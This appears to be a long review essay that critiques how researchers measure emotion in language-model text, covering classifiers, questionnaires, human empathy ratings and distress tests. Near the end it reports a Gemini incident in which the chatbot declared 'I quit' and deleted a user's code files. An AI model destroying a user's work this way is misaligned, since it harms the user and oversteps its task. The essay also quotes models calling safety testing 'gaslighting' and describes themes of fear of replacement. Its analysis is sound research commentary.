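With these error rates, a study would report that people express anger twice as often as the model, 38 percent against 19, when the two actually express it equally often. The detector would find twice as much anger in the human text at any shared true rate. It could even reverse a real difference. If 60 percent of the model's texts and 40 percent of the people's were angry, the detector would flag 26 percent of the model's texts and 38 percent of the people's.

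Researchers often check a detector by reading some of the texts it flagged. Here, they would find 84 percent of the labels correct in both sources (last row of the table) and might conclude that the detector works equally well on each. They would miss the 240 angry model texts that it didn't flag, however many flagged texts they read. To find those, they would have to read unflagged texts too.

In this example, the detector makes the model look less emotional than it is, but a detector can also make a model look more emotional. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, GPT-4.1 recognised 58 percent of the human transcripts labelled as disappointed, but 88 percent of the generated texts that readers labelled that way. If a fifth of the texts in each source conveyed disappointment, GPT-4.1 would correctly detect it in about 12 percent of all the human texts and 18 percent of all the generated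 ones. False alarms would raise both rates, and they also differed between sources. GPT-4.1 found some emotion in 61 percent of the neutral human transcripts and in 36 percent of the neutral generated texts. An evaluator therefore can't infer the direction of the bias just from knowing that a detector learned from human text. To correct for the bias, the evaluator needs the detector's sensitivity and specificity on each source, measured against readers' labels for the kind of text the study uses.

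## Comparisons of emotion in human and model text

He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced the term "affective alignment" and gave the best-known evidence that the emotions expressed in model text do not match those in human text. They tested 36 language models on two contentious topics. For nearly all the models, the emotions in their tweets differed more from those in American liberals' tweets, and from those in American conservatives' tweets, than the two groups' differed from each other. A trained classifier scored the emotions, so this finding depends on the classifier making the same mistakes on models' tweets as on people's.

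### How affective alignment is calculated

He et al. used about 9 million tweets on COVID-19 and 12 million on abortion, and sorted the users who posted them into liberals and conservatives by the news sites they linked to. They divided each topic into about 25 narrower ones, such as mask mandates, and had every model write 2,000 tweets on each. They used ten prompt wordings, such as "Draft a tweet discussing" the topic. SpanEmo, a classifier built on BERT, then scored all the tweets for 11 emotions, including anger, joy, optimism and pessimism. This gave a distribution of emotions for each model and each political group on every narrow topic.

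Affective alignment, S, is the average similarity of two such distributions over *n* topics:

S = (1/n) × Σ (1 − JSD(P, Q))

Here P is the people's distribution on a topic, Q is the model's, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance between them. Let M be the average of P and Q. The sum of p × log₂(p/m) over the emotions measures how far P is from M, where p and m are an emotion's shares in P and M. JSD is the square root of the average of this sum and the same sum for Q. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no emotion in common, so an S of 1 means the distributions are identical.

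Before this step, He and colleagues adjusted the distributions so that confusing similar emotions counts less than confusing different ones. They took the similarities from Plutchik's wheel, which puts fear opposite anger and optimism fairly close to anger. Anger therefore has a similarity of 0.625 to optimism but only 0.375 to pessimism. A model that replaced anger with optimism would lose less alignment than one that replaced it with pessimism, although most readers would probably consider optimism the bigger change.

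No value of S is obviously high or low, so He and colleagues used the similarity between liberals and conservatives as a baseline. Nearly all the models scored below it, even when instructed to write as a liberal or a conservative. GPT-3.5 resembled people less than the base models did, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. On mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2 expressed much less anger and disgust than people did, and much more optimism. Every model was closer to liberals than to conservatives on COVID-19, but the models showed no significant lean on abortion.

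### Whether SpanEmo works on model text

He and colleagues did not check SpanEmo on the models' tweets. They report an F1 of 0.71 on a standard set of human tweets and an average accuracy above 0.9 on some of the human tweets about abortion. The accuracy figure is limited evidence because a classifier can score high while missing rare emotions. If 5 percent of tweets express fear, a classifier that never detects fear is 95 percent accurate for fear.

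The paper acknowledges that the classifier is imperfect but argues that applying it to both collections "mitigates the impact" of its errors. This is true only if the error rates are similar on both. Alsadhan found that classifiers trained on human text did very badly on model tweets, although the cause is unclear. Dorn and colleagues' tests on African American English showed that SpanEmo's error rates also differ between groups of people.

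An invented example shows how unequal error rates could produce He and colleagues' finding. Suppose that 40 percent of the first camp's tweets are angry, and so are 40 percent of a model's. With the error rates used earlier to illustrate a false gap, the detector labels 38 percent of the camp's tweets as angry and 19 percent of the model's. If "angry" and "not angry" are the only labels, the average distribution M is 28.5 percent angry and 71.5 percent not angry. The calculation is then:

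- Distance of the camp from M: 0.38 × log₂(0.38/0.285) + 0.62 × log₂(0.62/0.715) = 0.030
- Distance of the model from M: 0.19 × log₂(0.19/0.285) + 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.715) = 0.035
- JSD: the square root of (0.030 + 0.035) / 2, which is 0.18
- S: 1 − 0.18 = 0.82

In a hypothetical second camp, 30 percent of tweets are angry. The detector has the same error rates on all human text, so it labels 31 percent of this camp's tweets as angry.

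| Pair | S from true rates | S from observed rates |
|---|---|---|
| Model and first camp | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Model and second camp | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| First camp and second camp | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The model's text expresses anger exactly as often as the first camp's, but its observed rate is further from both camps' rates than those are from each other, and it is closer to the second camp's. A detector that misses anger in model text makes a model look closer to whichever camp is less angry, whatever the model's politics. He and colleagues suggest that the models leaned liberal on COVID-19 because they had learned from social media, where liberal views dominate. Unequal error rates could also have contributed.

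The example shows only that He and colleagues could be wrong. Its error rates are invented, and the real study measured 11 emotions and adjusted for similarity. One of the study's results also suggests that the finding isn't purely an artifact. When He and colleagues asked models to write as conservatives, the measured emotions became more negative, so SpanEmo can detect at least some negative emotion in model text. But it may still miss more negative emotion in model text than in human text. Having people label a few hundred tweets from each source could settle the question.

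### Comparing one writer with a crowd

The baseline would be a problem even with a perfect classifier. Each camp's distribution is an average over many people, and averages of large groups tend to be similar even if their members are not. Suppose half the people in the first camp write angry tweets 70 percent of the time and the other half do so 10 percent of the time, so the camp's average is 40 percent. Measured without error, S between the camp and each of its members is 0.74 for the angry half and 0.70 for the calm half. Both values are lower than the S of 0.91 between the two camps, so by He and colleagues' standard, everyone in the first camp is misaligned with it.

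The models that He et al. tested produced a narrower range of emotions than people did, as one would expect if each model wrote like a single person. This is a shortcoming in a model meant to simulate a population, but for a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, a fairer question is whether the emotions in its text fall within the range found among individual people. He et al. could have answered this by calculating S between individual Twitter users and each user's own camp.

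The people and the models also had different tasks. People who tweet about mask mandates usually have a reason to, such as an argument in a shop that morning, while the models wrote in response to a prompt. People in both camps chose when to tweet and were reacting to the same events, which would make them similar to each other and different from any writer working on request. People paid to write 2,000 tweets about masks might also be less angry.

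### Later evidence

The 36 models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on current ones. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compares models with human norms, but it uses questionnaires. The closest later test of written text is *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025), in which nine open models replied to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. This is a better comparison because each model replied to a post that a human user had answered, and received a description of how that user writes.

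A classifier trained to tell the models' replies from people's was right at least 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After the researchers tried to make the replies more human, accuracy was still 70 to 80 percent. In a second analysis, toxicity scores were among the most useful clues on all three platforms. Counts of words for positive emotion, affection and optimism also differed between people and models on more than one platform.

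Pagan and colleagues scored toxicity with another BERT classifier and counted words using a lexicon, so they have shown that the wording differs, but not that readers would perceive different emotions. Eight of the nine models were small, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the results may not apply to the leading chatbots.

One result does agree with He and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 was further from both camps than the base models were. Models trained to follow instructions wrote less like people than base models did. Because the two studies used different tasks and instruments, this shared pattern is more credible than the exact scores in either. It is also unsurprising, since developers train chatbots to be polite and many people are impolite on social media.

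### Flatter or more emotional?

Studies also differ on whether model text is more or less emotional than human text. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to turn emotional posts about climate change into neutral text. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models added emotional words to the essays they edited.

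*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveyed 44 studies. Three found that model text was more neutral than human text, but results differed on whether it was more positive or more negative. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2023) found less negative emotion in model-written news than in human-written news. *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) found that model-written hotel reviews were more emotional than those written by people.

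| Study | What the models wrote | Compared with | Instrument | Result for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Replies to climate posts, and continuations of them | The original posts | Trained classifier | More neutral |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Revisions of student essays | The students' own revisions | Lexicon | More positive and negative words |
| Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues | Opening paragraphs of news articles | The published openings | Trained classifier | Less fear and disgust, more joy |
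| Markowitz and colleagues | Hotel reviews | People's reviews | Automated text analysis | More emotional |

Models did a different task in each of these studies, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Differences in instrument, task, genre and prompt could explain most of the disagreement.

### Differences between instruments

The best evidence that the choice of classifier matters comes from two versions of one study. The first version of Xu and colleagues' paper appeared in January 2025 as *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Both versions used 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit posts about climate change. In one task, the models continued a post as if they were its author. In the other, they received the post as a chat message, without instructions, and replied to it. Both versions tested Gemma 2 and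 Llama 3, and the later one added Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers also replaced the original classifier, which had 11 emotion labels and no "neutral", with one that had seven labels, including "neutral".

| Gemma's text for angry Reddit posts | Classifier without "neutral" | Classifier with "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations labelled angry | 62% | 34% |
| Label for more than half of the replies | Anticipation or optimism | Neutral |

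The first version concludes that Gemma amplifies anger when it continues a post and that both models lean towards positive emotions in replies. According to the second version's abstract, all the models weaken negative emotions and prefer a neutral tone. The models may have written new texts for the second version, but the change of labels is a more likely cause of the difference. For example, a classifier with a "neutral" label can give it to an invented reply such as "Solar power is on course to overtake coal within ten years." Without that label, the reply would most likely get "anticipation" or "optimism" if the researchers assign each text its highest-scoring emotion.

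Classifier errors also make models look worse at preserving emotion than they are. Diallo and colleagues apparently used the same seven-label classifier, and they cite an accuracy of 66 percent on a balanced test set, where guessing would give about 14 percent. If a model preserved the emotion of every post, the classifier would label both the post and the continuation correctly only 44 percent of the time (0.66 × 0.66). If its errors were random, it would make the same mistake on both texts in another 2 percent of cases. The measured rate of preservation would therefore be about 45 percent.

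That makes Gemma's 34 percent for anger and 38 percent for fear look much better. The calculation is rough, because real errors aren't random and some emotions are more common than others. It also doesn't explain why only 10 percent of joyful posts and 1 percent of surprised ones kept their label, or why more than half of the replies were labeled neutral, which random errors would not cause. But some of the replies labeled neutral may not seem neutral to readers, since Diallo and colleagues' classifier missed the mild joy that readers saw in their model's ordinary text.

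Xu and colleagues also compared the intensity of emotions in model and human text, but these results are unusable as published. The same seven rows appear for both Reddit and Twitter, with different emotion labels. For example, the row for anger on Reddit is identical to the row for disgust on Twitter. Taken literally, the Reddit results mean that all four models' replies were less neutral than the original posts, which contradicts the paper's main conclusion. The discussion section also says that anger and fear increased in most cases, while the abstract says that models weaken negative emotions.

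Some instruments may not measure emotion at all. Pyreddy and Zaman (2025), in *EmoXpt*, report that 90 percent of ChatGPT's replies to tweets about AI were positive, compared with 27 percent of people's comments. They used the K-means algorithm to divide ChatGPT's replies into two groups of similar texts, and separately did the same with people's comments. They then treated one group in each pair as positive and the other as negative. But K-means doesn't use sentiment labels, so it could just as well have separated long replies from short ones, or replies that begin with a disclaimer from the rest. The researchers checked how cleanly the groups separated, but that doesn't show what distinguishes them, so the percentages are not evidence about emotion.

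### Emotional words in impersonal prose

Abdulhai and colleagues designed a much better comparison because people and models had the same task and the same starting text. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students had written essays about self-driving cars, received expert feedback and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the original drafts and the feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

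The researchers counted emotion words with the NRC lexicon. The students' revisions typically changed the density of words for each emotion by less than 5 percent. When the models made general revisions to the essays, positive words rose by 37 to 54 percent, negative words by 24 to 38 percent and words associated with trust by 17 to 53 percent. The paper's introduction describes this as roughly doubling positive and negative sentiment, but the increases are much smaller than that.

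The density of emotion words also rises when a model deletes other words. The models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and determiners, such as "the" and "this", by 25 to 50 percent. For example, a 200-word passage with 10 positive words, 16 pronouns and 20 determiners has a positive-word density of 5.0 percent. If a model deletes 8 pronouns and 8 determiners, the density rises to 5.4 percent, an increase of about 9 percent, even though the model added no positive words.

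Such deletions can explain only a small part of the rise that Abdulhai and colleagues found. A larger part probably comes from adjectives, which were 57 to 90 percent more common in the models' revisions than in the drafts. But extra adjectives don't necessarily make an essay feel more emotional. One student's draft mentions "the death of an Arizona woman", which GPT-5-mini's revision replaces with "the fatal Arizona collision". A lexicon could list one word in the first phrase as negative and two in the second, but many readers would find the first more moving because it mentions a person.

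The revisions also scored higher on LIWC's measure of analytical language, so the models may well have made the essays more formal and impersonal while adding emotion words. If so, the revisions would score higher for emotion on a lexicon, but a reader or a classifier might rate them lower. Abdulhai and colleagues did not ask readers to rate the essays' emotion, so the published results can't confirm this.

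*DSIPA* (2026) offers some indirect support for the view that model text is emotionally flatter to begin with. Its method for detecting model text uses a language model to rewrite a passage with an instruction such as "Polish this into a machine-like objective tone." Measured sentiment changed less in model-written passages than in human ones, as it would if the model-written passages had less emotion to remove. But the rewriting model may also make fewer changes to a passage that already resembles its own style.

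### Differences between tasks and genres

Xu and colleagues compared the models' replies with the posts they answered. But people who reply to a furious post aren't always furious, and some try to calm the author down. A neutral reply from a model therefore differs in emotion from the post, but it may be similar to the replies people write. A model's reply should be compared with human replies to the same post, which are plentiful on Reddit. The comparison is fairer in the continuation task, where the model has to write as the original author.

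In the news study, the journalists had more information than the models. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues gave six base models the headline of a *New York Times* article and the first three words of its opening paragraph, and had them write the rest. The journalists had written their openings from the full story. If the headline were "Storm Hits Coast", a reporter who knew that a flood had killed 12 people could write a more frightening opening than a model that didn't. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that people writing from the headline alone would be a better comparison, but say that it would have been very costly.

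The news study used base models, which have had no training as polite assistants, so that training can't be why their news contained less fear and disgust. In their survey, Terčon and Dobrovoljc describe the finding as less fear and anger, but Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found about as much anger in the models' text as in the journalists'. Negative emotion increased with size in the Llama models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, so the gap might not exist for larger models.

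Hotel reviews have a different problem, because a model has to invent the stay it describes. Markowitz and colleagues compared ChatGPT's reviews with people's, using 1,200 reviews in total. *MAiDE-up* (2024), which presents a dataset of 10,000 real and 10,000 model-written hotel reviews, classes all the model-written ones as fake. Someone who invents a stay has fewer details to report than a real guest, who can complain about a dripping tap, and may use words like "wonderful" and "unforgettable" instead. If people's fake reviews are as emotional as ChatGPT's, the difference between ChatGPT's reviews and real ones comes from inventing the experience, not from being written by a model. Reviews that people have invented are therefore a better comparison for ChatGPT's than real ones.

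Genre also affects how much emotion a model is likely to express. Most news articles leave out the reporter's feelings, while hotel reviews are supposed to say whether the guest was happy. A model that exaggerates these conventions would write less emotional news and more enthusiastic reviews than people do. This would fit both results, but researchers would have to test one model on both genres with the same instrument to confirm it.

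### Differences between prompts

Prompts can change the measured emotion even when the model, topic and instrument stay the same. In He and colleagues' study, 8 of the 12 instruction-trained models produced COVID-19 text with emotions closer to a political camp's when told to write as its members. Asking for a conservative tweet tended to bring the text's emotions closer to those of liberals as well, probably because it produced a wider range of emotions, including more negative ones. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, the emotional changes were larger when the models did not receive the expert's feedback.

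Only 9 of the 44 studies in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey used more than one prompt, and none of those 9 focused on how the language differed between prompts. The most common model was GPT-3.5, which first appeared in 2022 and was used in 25 of the studies. Many published claims about how AI expresses emotion therefore describe one old model's responses to one prompt.

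## Questionnaires given to models, and people's ratings of model replies

Some studies of emotion in models don't use a detector. Instead, researchers have a model fill in a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people, or they ask people to rate the model's replies. This removes the risk that a classifier mislabels the text, but the score can still depend on the prompt's wording, who the raters are, and what they believe about the reply's author.

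### A mood questionnaire before and after bad news

An early example is EmotionBench, which Huang, Lam and colleagues introduced in *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (2023). They searched psychology papers and collected 428 situations that reliably provoke one of eight negative emotions, such as guilt or jealousy. They sorted these situations into 36 groups, which they call factors. Their main questionnaire lists ten positive feelings, such as "excited", and ten negative ones, such as "upset". The respondent rates each from 1 to 5, so the positive and negative totals each run from 10 to 50.

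Huang and colleagues first had each model fill in the questionnaire without any situation. They then prompted it to imagine being the protagonist of a situation, such as someone who can't keep promises to their children, and to fill in the questionnaire again. They treated the change in score as the emotion the situation evoked. People recruited online followed the same steps and gave 1,266 responses. Each "after" score in the table is the "before" score plus the average change.

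| | Positive, before | Positive, after | Negative, before | Negative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0 | 22.9 | 13.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.0 | 33.2 | 22.7 | 29.7 |

Huang and colleagues originally tested five models from OpenAI and Meta, later added two more, and concluded that none aligned strongly with people. After a situation was described, GPT-4 and people had almost the same positive score, but they had started from different places. Before the description, GPT-4 gave nearly every positive feeling the top rating and every negative feeling the bottom one. Its positive score then fell by 27.6 points, compared with 5.1 for people, so the changes alone make GPT-4 appear to overreact.

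That first score is hard to interpret because a model at the start of a conversation, unlike a person, has no earlier events that day to report on. Its answers may reflect a cheerful manner learned in training, or just a tendency to give positive answers on questionnaires. The second score is easier to interpret because the model has a situation to work from, so its answers show how it predicts someone in that situation would feel. It could give those answers without having the feelings, as a novelist could when filling in the form for a grieving character.

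The unreliable starting point also undermines Huang and colleagues' claim that models feel no envy at other people's good luck and even take some pleasure in it. They base this on a situation in which someone buys something and then learns that an acquaintance paid much less for it. They report that all the models' negative scores fell, but GPT-4's could not have fallen because it was already 10, the lowest possible.

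GPT-3.5 also filled in eight questionnaires that measure emotions less directly, with statements such as "Once in a while I can't control the urge to strike another person". Only its depression score changed after it had imagined a relevant situation. Huang and colleagues conclude that it couldn't connect different situations that evoke the same emotion. But an argument with a classmate probably wouldn't change most people's answers to the statement about striking someone either, because it describes how a person usually behaves. The human participants filled in only the mood questionnaire, so the study doesn't show whether their answers would have changed.

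Huang and colleagues also looked for effects beyond the questionnaires by asking GPT-3.5 to describe people of various ethnicities, genders and sexualities. The model never refused when the prompt described no situation, but it refused 12.5 percent of the time after positive situations and 29.5 percent after negative ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's emotional state influences its behaviour. A simpler explanation is that an upsetting story followed by a question about ethnicity is more likely to trigger a safety filter.

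### Averages that hide a lack of variety

*Expressing Social Emotions*, from April 2026, tested whether models' answers reflect how emotional expression differs between cultures. It builds on an earlier study in which 598 people in the United States, Mexico and Chile rated how strongly they would express emotions in situations such as doing well in an exam. "Engaging" emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, connect people, while "disengaging" emotions, such as pride and anger, assert the individual. European Americans expressed disengaging emotions more strongly, and Latin Americans expressed engaging ones more strongly.

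Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, answered the same questions on a scale from 1 to 6. The prompt began "Imagine you are like a human, capable of feeling emotions" and then assigned a nationality. All six models rated engaging emotions higher for both groups, so they were wrong about European Americans. This matters to anyone who wants to use models in place of survey participants. But the models were playing a type of person, so their answers provide little evidence of how they express emotion when they aren't playing anyone.

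The models' answers also varied far less than people's. The researchers measured variety as the effective number of scale points in use:

N_eff = exp(−Σ p_i × ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of answers at point *i*. N_eff is 6 if the answers are spread evenly over all six points and 1 if they are all the same. For the United States, N_eff was 4.94 for people and averaged 2.79 for the models. For Mexico and Chile, it was 5.26 for people and about 3.3 and 3.2 for the models.

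A comparison of averages can miss this completely, as an invented example with 100 answers from each source shows:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Model | 0 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

The averages are identical, but 20 of the people would express the emotion strongly (a rating of 5 or 6), while only 5 of the model's answers are that high. Anyone using the model to predict how a crowd will react would miss most of the strong reactions.

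Low variety also affects statistical tests. The original human study used analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with variation within them. The researchers couldn't use it on the models because some answers hardly varied. They switched to other tests, but these only partly solve the problem. If a model rates friendliness 5 and pride 4 in nearly all of its 190 runs, the difference will be highly significant, but this shows only that the model repeats its answers.

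Some of the repetition probably comes from the design. The American participants were 198 different people, whereas each model received the same short description of one American 190 times. Giving each run a different biography would be a fairer test. Ogg and colleagues had also found less variation between runs than between people when models rated words and pictures. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, usually made little difference. Qwen 3's answers became more varied, but they matched people's less well.

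The format of the questions also mattered. When asked directly which group would be more expressive overall, five of the six models gave answers that contradicted their ratings. Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi 4 switched to the correct answer, Latin Americans, while Mistral and Qwen switched away from it. Language may explain part of this, since Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings were also correct when the Latin American prompts were in English rather than Spanish. But switching to English made no such difference for Mistral or Qwen.

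### Chatbots as therapy clients

*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. A researcher playing the therapist promised to keep the model "safe, supported and heard" and asked about its early experiences, relationships and unresolved conflicts. The models then filled in clinical questionnaires while still in the role of client. Gemini compared its training on human feedback to "Strict Parents" and described safety testing as "gaslighting on an industrial scale". Claude repeatedly declined the role. Dolan (2026) reported the study for the news site PsyPost in *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, with a headline about a chaotic childhood and parental punishment.

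One of the questionnaires, the GAD-7, has seven questions about anxiety and is scored from 0 to 21. For people, 10 marks moderate anxiety and 15 severe anxiety. ChatGPT in its extended thinking mode scored 12 when it received one question per message, and 0 when it received all seven at once. On a questionnaire about worry, its score fell from 80, the highest possible, to 16, the lowest, with the same change. ChatGPT often recognised a questionnaire when it received all the questions together, and then gave healthy answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored in the severe range either way.

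The therapist's manner had an even larger effect. In 100 sessions, the researchers varied the therapist's style and gave the GAD-7 one question at a time. Scores were moderate or severe in 80 percent of sessions with a warm therapist and 96 percent of sessions in the style of cognitive therapy. No sessions with a neutral therapist, or with one who kept firm boundaries, had moderate or severe scores.

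One objection is that the prompts lead the models to tell this story. HMP Global's *Can AI chatbots experience trauma?* reports that many researchers think the models may be imitating accounts of trauma in their training data. A therapist's question about unresolved conflicts prompts a chatbot to describe one, and the chatbot has little in its own past to draw on besides its training.

Khadangi and colleagues reply that no prompt described training as traumatic, and that the stories still appear when the conversation changes. They counted how often 11 themes came up, including training, constraints, shame and fear of replacement. Erasing the conversation before each question changed the count by only 0.13 standard deviations. Telling a model that its emotional account was wrong did not detectably reduce the count, and the themes also came up in a performance review with no therapist.

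This is good evidence that the themes don't depend on a long conversation in which a model gradually adopts a role. It is weaker evidence against role-play, because a single question can set up a role. Some of the themes are also facts about chatbots. An answer such as "I learned from a large amount of text, and my developers limit what I can say" would probably count towards training and constraints, though it contains no distress. The distress was much less stable. When the therapist kept firm boundaries, the models still described their training and constraints in technical terms, but they attributed far fewer feelings to themselves.

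The questionnaire results also contradict each other. All three models scored comparatively low on neuroticism, a personality trait that includes a tendency to worry, but Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 76 out of 80 on the worry questionnaire. In people, high worry usually goes with high neuroticism. Clinicians can check a patient's score against an interview and the patient's daily life, but there is no independent report to check a chatbot's score against.

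Khadangi and colleagues worry that a chatbot that describes itself as ashamed and punished could affect vulnerable users who came to it for help. They don't claim that the models suffer, and their concern is reasonable even if the self-description is entirely role-play.

### Why readers prefer the models' sympathy

People's ratings of a model's replies don't depend on the model's account of itself. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 101 Reddit posts by people looking for support. They hired 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields to write replies, and had three models reply to the same posts. Then 500 other people rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them.

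| Writer | Average empathy rating | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.71 | 234 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.18 | 234 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.14 | 147 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.20 | 166 |

The models' advantage agrees with earlier research, including a review in which all 19 results favoured AI. Longer replies don't explain the advantage, since Llama and Qwen wrote much less than people did. The instructions may explain some of it. The models had to write as a "peer supporter", and the people as a close friend of the person who posted. A close friend might joke or disagree, which a stranger reading the exchange could easily mistake for a lack of sympathy.

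People's ratings also depend on who they think wrote the reply. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated a reply as less empathic when they were told that an AI had written it. Ratings by people who don't know who wrote a reply are therefore a good measure of how the words come across, but they probably overstate how empathic the same words seem to a chatbot's user, who knows an AI wrote them.

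To find out what readers might be responding to, the researchers divided the replies into ten tactics and gave each a letter. For example, P stands for paraphrasing the person's situation, V for validating their feelings, A for advice, I for information, X for expressing the writer's own emotion and E for encouragement. They then looked for common sequences. Most of the models' replies began with this one:

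X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+

Square brackets mean any one of the letters inside them, a plus sign means one or more of the preceding item in a row, and a question mark means that the preceding item is optional. Suppose a reply reads: "I'm so sorry. They passed you over twice, and anyone would be hurt by that. You could ask your manager for feedback." Its sequence is XPVA, which fits the template. A reply that begins "The same thing happened to me" doesn't fit, because the template doesn't include the writer's own experiences.

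The full template then alternates reassurance with more advice. It matched 83 to 90 percent of the models' replies and 40 percent of the human replies. In a second study, with 1,000 new posts and newer versions of the models, it matched 60 to 83 percent of the models' replies and 6 percent of the human replies. But these human replies were popular Reddit comments instead of commissioned replies, and 68 percent of them mentioned the commenter's own experiences.

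The gap between models and people may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers seem to have developed the template largely from patterns in the models' replies. A template developed from human replies would presumably fit human replies better. But the models' consistency across three companies and two generations is hard to dismiss.

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the models' replies score well because people like the template. This is plausible, but the models' replies could also differ from human ones in other ways, such as smoother prose. A direct test would be whether participants rated human replies that fit the template higher than those that didn't. Each participant rated only four to eight replies, whereas someone who confides in a chatbot every evening would see the template far more often and might tire of it.

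### Recognising an emotion and responding to it

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, found that the models best at recognising emotions often don't write the best replies. They tested nine models in English and Chinese. Some tasks had correct answers, such as choosing the emotion in a story from a list of 62 or judging how serious a crisis was. In others, the models wrote supportive replies, which a judge compared in pairs. The researchers used the wins and losses to calculate Elo ratings, as is done for chess players.

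| Model (English results) | Correct answers | Rating for replies | Rank for replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 1,041 | 7th |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 949 | 8th |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 1,263 | 1st |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0% | 1,164 | 2nd |

Across all nine models, the published averages for the two scores correlate at −0.08 in English and −0.25 in Chinese, so models that did better at one task did not tend to do better at the other. But nine models are too few to rule out a real link, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the English correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.6.

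Lv and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the replies after comparing several models' judgments with those of professional counsellors. Gemini was also one of the models being rated, but its seventh place in English suggests that it didn't simply favour its own replies. The scoring rules are a bigger concern because they penalise stock phrases, formal lists and long replies. GPT-5, which often responds with structured advice, came last in English for natural expression but second for helping the user cope, so its poor overall rating depends partly on how much style counts.

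Lv and colleagues conclude that users find formulaic replies inauthentic, but no users rated the replies. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' study, people preferred replies that mostly followed a template. Both results could be right, because people may like a template when they read only a few replies, while a judge told to penalise stock phrases will mark it down every time. Anyone evaluating whether a chatbot's replies seem warm should therefore check what the rater was told to reward.

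The tasks with correct answers also have strict scoring. In one example, a junior employee asks a critical colleague, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose grievance as the hidden emotion, but the correct label was aversion or dissatisfaction. No model scored above 38.3 percent on hidden emotions in English. The models had 62 labels to choose from, so some of their wrong answers were probably close in meaning to the correct one.

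*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that scored a chatbot on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbot did well on empathy but struggled to adapt its techniques to individual users.

### Claims that ratings can support

Readers' ratings measure perceived emotion directly, but the readers in these studies were not the people in trouble. To find out whether a reply helped, researchers would have to ask the person who received it, preferably some time later.

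A questionnaire supports a narrower claim, which should include the conditions under which the model answered. It is accurate to write that ChatGPT scored in the moderate range for anxiety when a supportive therapist asked one question at a time. "ChatGPT is moderately anxious" omits those conditions and treats an answer given in a role as a fact about the model. Neither a high anxiety score nor a high empathy rating can show whether the model has an internal state that corresponds to the emotion.

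## Tests that score a model's expressions of distress

From June to early August 2025, users of Google's Gemini shared conversations in which the chatbot repeatedly insulted itself (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1173*). TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* quotes a message in which Gemini wrote "I quit" and said it was deleting the user's entire project. It then deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'*. In another conversation, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family and all possible universes, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, by PC Gamer's count. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, said Gemini was "not having that bad of a day" and blamed "an annoying infinite looping bug".

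A looping bug could explain the 86 repetitions, since language models sometimes get stuck when each copy of a phrase makes another copy more likely. It doesn't explain why the phrase was self-critical. Screenshots can't show how often this happens or whether other chatbots do it, because people mostly share the strangest conversations, so Soligo and colleagues built tests to find out.

### Rejecting every answer

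The tests have eight conditions in five categories. In each condition, a model answers a question and the user rejects the answer, however good it is.

| Category | Task | User's reaction | Answers per conversation | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Number puzzles with no solution | Neutral rejection | 3 | 2,000 |
| Simple questions | Facts and opinions, such as the capital of France | Neutral rejection | 3 | 400 |
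| Tones | Number puzzles with no solution | Aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic rejection | 3 | 600 |
| Everyday requests | 20 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations | Neutral rejection | 5 | 800 |
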